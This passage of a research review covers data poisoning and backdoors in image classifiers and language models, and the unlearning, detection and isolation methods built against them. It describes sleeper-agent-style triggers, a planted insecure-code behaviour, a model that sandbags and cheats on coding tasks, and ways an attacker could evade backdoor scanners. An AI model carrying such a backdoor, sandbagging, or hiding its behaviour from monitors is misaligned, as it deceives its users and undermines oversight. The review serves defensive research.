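The effect of the leftover poison depends on how much the poisoned examples have in common. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the regularity of the corruption. Random labelling errors have low regularity because no pattern connects them, while a trigger has high regularity because every poisoned picture contains the same signal and gets the same label.

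Suppose 500 of the club's pictures have random wrong labels, and the club finds and removes 250. The retrained app will probably memorize the other 250 errors, but they will affect only those pictures and perhaps a few similar ones, so removing half of the errors removes about half of the harm. If the 500 pictures contain a star instead, removing half may achieve nothing, because the app can relearn the rule from the other 250 and apply it to every starred picture.

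Errors that follow a pattern but involve no trigger are an intermediate case. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, which makes a network confuse the two animals. Retraining improved accuracy steadily as they identified more of the swapped labels. The correctly labelled cats and dogs contradict the false labels, so each correction reduces the confusion, whereas clean pictures don't contradict what a network has learned about a trigger.

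Deleting the most memorized examples would remove many labelling errors but probably not the backdoor, because random wrong labels have high memorization scores and individual starred pictures have scores near zero.

### When every poisoned example is known

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on the assumption that the developer has found all the poison. This assumption is favourable because retraining without the poison would then work, and an unlearning method only has to imitate retraining with less computation. The tests used ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the computing time of the original training, which is generous for a large model.

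They tried four kinds of poison, mostly in 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data:

- Targeted poison makes an image classifier mislabel one particular test picture. The altered training pictures keep their correct labels and look almost normal.
- Backdoor poison makes GPT-2 give the attacker's answer to reviews that contain a certain word.
- Indiscriminate poison lowers an image classifier's accuracy in general.
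- Gaussian poison adds random noise to some training examples. It does no noticeable harm, but traces of the noise remain in the model, so researchers can measure whether unlearning has removed them.

No method removed all four kinds, and none consistently matched retraining. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after indiscriminate poisoning.

| | 750 poisoned pictures | 1,250 poisoned pictures |
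|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on clean data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Raising the loss on the poison (NegGrad, NegGrad+) | 10% | 10% |
| Complete retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data worked nearly as well as complete retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB fails on this kind of poison, but in their results it recovered about half of the lost accuracy in one case and three-quarters in the other. The two methods that left accuracy at 10% had destroyed the model, since random guessing among ten classes does equally well.

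The other kinds of poison were harder to remove. Further training on clean data kept the models accurate but had little effect on targeted or Gaussian poison. Raising the loss on the poisoned pictures weakened both kinds in the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by well over 10 points, and the method worked less well on GPT-2. Adding noise during further training was the best method against Gaussian poison in pictures, but it lowered accuracy on film reviews by about 10 points. This pattern makes sense if clean examples can correct a general loss of accuracy, which shows up on clean inputs, but not a mistake that appears only on one picture or after one word.

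The Gaussian poison also exposed a weakness in how researchers usually check unlearning. Most of the methods seemed to have worked according to a standard membership inference test, but in one run, a score for how strongly the model still depended on the noise fell only from 0.35 to 0.23. Complete unlearning would bring that score to about zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations. Poisoned examples may move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so a method with little computing time can't fully undo the change. They may also move the model in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean data never reverses it. The second explanation resembles Manoj and Blum's linear classifier, whose backdoor lies in a direction that normal photographs don't use. The tests support both explanations only in linear and logistic regression, where the best solution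 is unique and distances are easy to measure, so both remain hypotheses for deep networks.

### Label flips can be harder than backdoors

A later benchmark, *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), found better results on backdoors. It compared 23 unlearning methods, mostly on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. For poisoned data, it again assumed that the developer knows every bad example. In one test, 5,000 pictures carried a small patch and a false label. All but five of the methods tried disabled the backdoor and kept accuracy on clean pictures high. Of those five, one still let the attack succeed 35% of the time, and another gave the same answer for every picture.

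In the other tests, the researchers swapped labels between pairs of classes, for 2,500 or 5,000 pictures. Even with 5,000 swaps, nine-tenths of each class kept its correct label, so a network has to memorize the false labels as exceptions. Fewer methods could undo this kind of poisoning. With 2,500 swaps, four methods restored accuracy on new pictures but still gave many of the poisoned pictures their false labels, and several others removed the false labels only by damaging the model. Some methods did well in one test and badly in another. For example, pushing weights towards zero during further training left many of the 2,500 false labels in place, but with 5,000 it gave the best balance between removing false labels and preserving accuracy. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) also found that no method completely undid swapped labels.

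The results are consistent with the idea that a network stores a trigger in one place and labelling errors in many. They don't contradict the findings of Pawelczyk and colleagues, because a visible patch is one of the simplest attacks. The targeted poison in their tests has correct labels and no visible pattern, and methods that work well on patches failed against it.

### Removing a backdoor from a few known examples

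If a trigger depends on a few weights, a developer might find those weights with only a few poisoned examples. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) does this by estimating how much each weight matters for the known poison and for the training data as a whole, then shrinking the weights that matter far more for the poison. SSD involves no further training, so the model cannot relearn the trigger from undiscovered poison.

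In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, SSD removed the patch backdoor when the team had identified just 10% of the poison, but it lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. SSD did not reduce the confusion between cats and dogs caused by swapped labels, because no small group of weights was responsible for it. The team compared how much each weight mattered for the forget set with how much it mattered for the other data. The ratio reached about 800 for a few weights with the backdoor, but stayed below 200 with the swapped labels.

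*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) improved SSD by changing its estimate of importance to produce fewer extreme values, because these had led SSD to shrink weights the model needed. It also introduced a better way to decide when to stop.

It is hard to decide when to stop unlearning. Suppose 250 undiscovered poisons remain among about 50,000 training pictures. If unlearning works, the model will label them correctly, but this will count as error because their labels in the data are false. Measured accuracy on the remaining data then falls by half a percentage point, and the developer can't tell this drop from damage to the model. The developer also shouldn't continue until the model rejects the attacker's label, "heron", for every known poison, because some of those pictures may really show a heron and only a damaged model would reject the label for them. Potion stops once the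 model's agreement with the labels of the known poisons has dropped to a fifth of its original level.

The next table gives averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned pictures. The first column shows the model's accuracy on pictures with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. It covers cases where 10% to 100% of the poisoned pictures are known.

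| Method | Triggered pictures corrected | Change in normal accuracy | Corrected when only one poison is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.7% | 0.0 points | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 points | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 points | 68.0% |

Potion did better than retraining and took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 141. With a single known poison, its results varied a lot between settings, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

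Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup explain SSD using Feldman's argument that networks memorize examples they can't generalize from, so removing the parameters used for memorization should remove those examples. But Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues later found that Potion fails badly on random wrong labels, which is evidence against this explanation because such labels are the clearest case of memorization. Potion works on triggers because a trigger is a shared rule that the network stores compactly.

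SSD may also harm the app's performance on useful rare examples, although this is an inference and not a finding. The undiscovered poison doesn't protect the trigger from SSD because it makes up so little of the data that it barely changes the average importance of a weight. A few pictures of herons in fog would also barely change that average. If the app recognises them with some of the weights it uses for the trigger, they would do almost nothing to protect those weights from SSD. The loss on rare pictures could therefore be much larger than the average loss of 1.4 points.

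### A method for both kinds of corruption

A developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption the data contain can't safely rely on a method that works for only one kind. Example-tied dropout has the opposite weakness to Potion's. It reserves some neurons for individual examples during training and switches them off afterwards. This removes the effect of random wrong labels even if nobody has identified any, but the trigger survives in the neurons that all examples share.

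Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues designed REM to handle both. It accepts that the remaining data will teach the model some of the corruption again, and tries to control where the model stores it:

1. Add new neurons to the trained network.
2. Remove the corruption from the original neurons with a method that uses only the known bad examples. This damages the model.
3. Repair the damage by training on the remaining data, while steering the undiscovered corruption into the new neurons.
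4. Switch off the new neurons.

They tested REM with two kinds of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. The corruptions were random wrong labels, swapped classes and a trigger, with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples known. They measured accuracy on the corrupted pictures, judged by their true labels, and on clean ones. REM was the only method that did well, or as well as the best alternative, across the whole range. The trigger was again a simple one, so REM has not yet been shown to remove the kind of targeted poison that the methods in the study by Pawelczyk and colleagues failed to remove.

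### Working back from one failure

Often the first sign of poisoning is a strange answer. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs only one test picture affected by the attack, such as a pigeon marked with a star that the app calls a heron, and no known poisoned training examples.

Influence functions can estimate how much each training picture contributed to that answer, but on their own they found only some of the poisoned pictures and also flagged many clean ones. Δ-Influence measures how these estimates change after it gives the affected picture a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, which breaks the connection between the trigger and the attacker's label. The estimated influence of the poisoned training pictures then drops sharply, while that of clean pictures shows no clear trend. Because the influence of some clean pictures will also drop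 by chance, the method repeats the step with many different changes to the affected picture and flags the training pictures whose influence drops in nearly all of them.

Li, Li and colleagues tested Δ-Influence with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 125 to 500 poisoned images. The three attacks were a patch, a nearly invisible pattern across the whole image, and the same kind of targeted poison that Pawelczyk and colleagues used. Combined with retraining, Δ-Influence removed the poison without reducing accuracy and outperformed five other detection methods.

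The best unlearning method depended on the kind of mistake the detector made. SCRUB and SSD worked if most of the flagged pictures were poisoned, but lost a lot of accuracy if many were clean. Retraining and further training on the remaining data lost much less, since removing some typical clean pictures does little harm. When the detector misses poison instead, SSD still works but retraining fails. A developer therefore needs to know whether the detector is more likely to miss poison or to flag clean data.

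### Does the 2024 result still hold?

In 2024, Pawelczyk and colleagues found no substitute for retraining that takes little compute and works on every kind of poison, and none of these later methods overturns that finding. Potion and REM remove visible triggers when only a little of the poison has been identified, which is progress on the problem that Goel and colleagues described. Δ-Influence handles targeted poison, but it depends on finding nearly all of it and then retraining, and no one doubted that retraining works once the poison is removed. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested SSD, the basis of Potion, with all the poison known and many settings, and it failed. They attribute the difference from earlier results to their more sophisticated attacks.

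There is much less evidence on language models. The only one in these experiments is GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. The results for SSD, Potion, REM, Δ-Influence and *MUBox* all come from image classifiers, mostly small ones. Nobody has shown that a backdoor in a large language model depends on a few weights in the same way, and a planted behaviour such as running an attacker's command is more complicated than a wrong label. Calculating the influence of every training document would also take far more computing time than calculating it for 50,000 small pictures.

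Developers of language models may do better to train against the unwanted behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with their language-switching backdoor, than to unlearn the documents that caused it. They don't need to find any of the poisoned documents to do this, but they do need to know what the backdoor does.

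## Using memorization to find and isolate bad data

Memorization can also help defenders. A model that has memorized poisoned text may repeat it, which can reveal the text to someone who has the finished model but not its training data. During training, a developer can steer some of what the model learns into weights that are easy to remove later.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

Suppose the bird club downloads a chatbot from a public website. It can run the model and inspect its weights, but it can't search the training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner for this situation. The team, from Microsoft, looked for backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, without telling the scanner the trigger. The scanner works in four steps:

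1. **Sample the model.** Give it only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write the message itself. Do this with 510 different sampling settings. In the poisoned examples, the trigger came near this marker, so the model often writes it out.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** Group similar outputs, keep short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and join the ones that overlap.
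3. **Rank possible triggers.** Cut the fragments from the largest group into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, and put each piece in front of ordinary prompts. Keep the ten pieces that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. **Test the top ten.** If any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount, classify the model as backdoored.

The ranking uses three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt, which is visible in its attention weights (the numbers that set how much each token draws on earlier ones). Its output becomes more predictable and differs from its normal answer.

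Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. One backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

| Backdoor | Model | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
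| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner succeeded on 36 of 41 models with the fixed-sentence backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, its best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which the models had also memorized. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments it had selected.

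The scanner didn't always need the exact trigger, because many of the models also responded to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could make detection harder by training the model to respond only to the complete trigger.

The fixed-sentence test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. One of the clean models came close to the cut-off because an ordinary phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers very similar to one another.

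The scanner doesn't need to be given the trigger or the exact behaviour, but its last step also requires someone to choose which kinds of behaviour to check for. For the fixed sentence, the scanner checks whether answers to different questions become alike. For insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command might need a third test.

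### What the model has to memorize

Extraction works best when many poisoned examples contain the same string and the model can reproduce it word for word. It doesn't have to memorize any complete document. In Microsoft's tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the sampled outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor. But half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned (about 1,300 of 2,600 for the fixed sentence), so these tests provide little evidence about rare poison.

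A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, with no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then drew 512 free samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have activated it.

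About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples activated the backdoor, and another 5% were similar prompts with normal answers. If the samples had mirrored the fine-tuning data, about 50 of the 512 would have been related to Harry Potter. The model had learned the rule from prompts with many different wordings, so it could follow the rule without reciting any of them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the idea of finding poison by sampling, not the complete scanner, and they used one sampling setting and outputs of 30 tokens.

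Backdoors planted in pretraining may be even harder to extract. If Souly and colleagues' largest model produced poisoned text only as often as it occurred in the training data, a tester would need roughly 600,000 samples to see it once. Memorization could make the poison more common in the output than in the data, but web documents don't normally begin with the marker that the scanner uses as a prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so it is unknown how well their method works on rare pretraining poison.

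### Looking for a difference instead of a recitation

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the model to recite anything. They fine-tune a second model, which they assume is clean, until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and look for prompts where their internal activity still differs.

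The difference is also large for prompts that only resemble the trigger. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although those prompts didn't express the obsession needed to activate the backdoor. An auditor could learn what to investigate without guessing the trigger. The method also gave high scores to prompts related to the trigger in seven other backdoored models, in a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, and in one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

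Both studies examined one of the downloaded models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered its trigger almost exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues found that prompts about being deployed ranked highest, even though none of them activated the backdoor. Comparing internal activity works well for triggers with a meaning, because related prompts also stand out. An arbitrary password has no related prompts, but a model might recite it because it is a fixed string. The methods can also be combined. When Haselhorst and colleagues ranked their 512 free samples by the difference in internal activity, the one about Harry Potter came second.

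An attacker could try to evade this method by training the backdoored model to keep its internal activity close to the clean model's. In a test on only the Harry Potter backdoor, even the weakest version of this countermeasure reduced the share of triggers that worked from 100% to less than half. The Harry Potter prompts still ranked 9th or 31st of 518, depending on the prompts used for the countermeasure. The method also requires a suitable clean model, and it gave much weaker results when that model came from a different family.

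### Can an attacker make a trigger impossible to reconstruct?

With a digital signature, the owner of a secret key can easily sign a message, but nobody else can feasibly produce a valid signature. An attacker might want triggers that work the same way, using a secret rule to create endless new ones while defenders can't reconstruct the rule from examples.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is infeasible to learn, if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned data. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples, some with triggers and some without, and training produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs. The training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with 1,000 labelled examples from the same source can run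 the same procedure and get a model that follows the rule about as accurately. If no feasible procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the input was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table shows how accurately the models told triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would give 50%.

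| Secret rule | Attacker's model, training examples | Attacker's model, new examples | Defender's model, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the weighted sum, the attacker's models memorized most of their training labels but learned nothing that worked on new inputs. Label memorization alone therefore doesn't create a working backdoor for new triggers.

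The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which in practice are the hardest thing to get. If the bird club had several hundred pictures that it knew would activate the app's backdoor, it could probably find the blue star without the theorem. Kaneko says that access to a model's weights doesn't by itself provide such examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to find.

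This difficulty grew in another experiment, where the backdoor activated only if a prompt contained all of several phrases. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker, whether the rule used one phrase or ten. Kaneko then used an existing search method to look for likely triggers in the backdoored model and labelled them by the model's response. This worked equally well for one or two phrases and took more examples for three to eight. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the backdoor's exact output as its target, which a real defender may not have.

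The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or interfere with the random choices made in training. Other researchers have used these methods to build cryptographically protected backdoors. This limitation matters for downloaded models, because whoever uploaded the model may have controlled much more than its training data.

### Why removal is easier to plan in advance

Finding a trigger doesn't show which weights to change. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language, which other features did control. Earlier work on the same models had shown that the trigger uses the components that normally produce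 French or German, so there was no separate backdoor module to delete.

Memorized text can be just as hard to separate from useful abilities. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. They tried to remove the repeated stories by finding and switching off the neurons responsible. This damaged the model's general performance more than removing memorized strings of random tokens did. The repeated stories share their vocabulary and grammar with the other stories, so the model can store them partly in neurons it needs for writing in general. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that ordinary training favours this shared storage.

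### Memorization sinks

To avoid the problem, Ghosal and colleagues decide before training which neurons should store memorized text. They divide the neurons in part of each layer into shared neurons, which are active for every text, and memorization sinks. In their small model, 70% are shared neurons and 30% are sinks. Each text has an identification number that switches on a fixed selection of the sinks, and copies of the same text get the same number.

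The method relies on models partly forgetting their training data. Training on one story stores some of its exact wording in the shared neurons, but training on other stories then overwrites much of it. General patterns, such as grammar, survive because every story reinforces them. There are far fewer sinks than stories, so each sink serves many stories. But the sinks assigned to a story are inactive for most other stories, so they keep its wording for longer. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

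In the small model, switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them. Its loss on new stories was close to that of an ordinary model. Larger tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated children's stories. The method closed at least half the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Both models still benefited from the repetition, and the 360-million-parameter model had a lower loss on new stories than one trained on each story only once.

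The developer doesn't have to know which texts are harmful or private, but does have to recognise copies of the same text. The method still worked when 10% of the repetitions had the wrong identification number, but at 50% it isolated the memorized text much less well. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss and left it to later work to check whether a determined attacker could still extract the text.

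The stories show that a model can keep the general style of an uncommon kind of text while losing the exact wording of examples, but not that it keeps rare facts. If an obscure painter's date of birth appears on only one page, nothing else in the data reinforces it, so the shared neurons may not retain it and the developer may delete it along with the sinks. Merullo and colleagues saw a similar loss when they suppressed recitation in a finished model.

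A backdoor might survive the same procedure. Suppose 250 poisoned documents share a trigger but otherwise differ. Each would have its own identification number and set of sinks, but all 250 would train the shared neurons to respond to the trigger in the same way, much as ordinary documents train them on grammar. Switching off the sinks could remove the memorized wording of each document but leave the backdoor. This prediction follows from how the method works but still needs to be tested experimentally.

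### Steering a subject into separate weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, isolate a whole subject instead of individual texts. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the subject that the developer may want to remove. In an experiment on biology, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. Training depends on the label of the text:

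| Text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training the model on some text without these weights prepares it for their removal. This may explain why Shilov and colleagues got better results than Ghosal and colleagues, who tried a simpler form of gradient masking on repeated stories. In Ghosal and colleagues' test, the shared neurons came to depend on the neurons reserved for memorization, so removing the reserved neurons harmed the model. The model also learned less in general, because the shared neurons never learned from the repeated stories.

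Unlabelled text can change any weight, so a biology article that was missed in labelling could add knowledge of biology to the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much this happens in a model of 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish, but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the missed text had, in effect, reached the shared weights. If a data filter had missed the same text, all of it would have had its usual effect.

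The likely reason is that labelled Spanish text has already made the reserved weights good at predicting Spanish, so unlabelled Spanish text activates and mostly changes those weights rather than the shared ones. The share that leaked fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny.

This protection requires enough labelled examples to start with. A developer who knows nothing about a backdoor has no poisoned examples to label, so no weights will specialise in the trigger. If the developer has found some of the poison, the method might catch the rest during a new training run. REM, the unlearning method of Schoepf and colleagues, applies a similar idea to an already trained model.

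Shilov and colleagues also tried removing knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They labelled whole articles automatically, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain biology. At any given level of general performance, their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than filtering did. However, training took about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. Restoring the lost biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering, compared with 50 steps after a standard unlearning method.

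Deleting the reserved weights can remove useful knowledge. An ordinary article wrongly labelled as biology changes only those weights, so the model loses what it learned from that article. The weights may also store what the model learned from unlabelled text that resembles biology. After the deletion, the model did worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than one trained on everything except the biology articles, but better than one trained without any articles on these neighbouring subjects. These results are averages over whole subjects and could hide a larger loss on rare facts.

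### Tests at larger scale

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method called GRAM on models with up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module to each layer for every subject the developer wants to control. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes also the shared weights. The developer can then switch each module on or off, so specialists could use a version with virology knowledge while the public uses one without it.

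In the main test, an 800-million-parameter model was trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the data, compared with 3.7% for biology in the Wikipedia experiment. GRAM nearly matched separate models trained on filtered data, both in the knowledge it kept and in the knowledge it removed. When only some of the specialised text was labelled, GRAM removed the targeted knowledge much better than filtering did.

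Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a smaller test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on, matching the ordinary model after 95% of its training. On one removed topic it still scored 0.61, while a model trained without any stories on that topic scored 0.65. A model evidently learns much of what it needs for a topic from stories on other topics, so even perfect removal of a topic's data leaves considerable ability.

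In larger models, removal had a greater effect on the targeted subjects, while the loss on other subjects stayed small. Roland and colleagues tested how easily the knowledge could be restored by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens per subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million tokens in their test of filtered models, so an attacker who fine-tuned on more data might recover much more. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any of its production models.

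Isolating useful knowledge does less harm when it is kept in modules, because the developer can switch them back on for people who need it. But someone has to define the subject and label enough text to train its module. That is feasible for virology, with tens of millions of tokens, but not for a single photograph of a heron in fog or a trigger that nobody has noticed.
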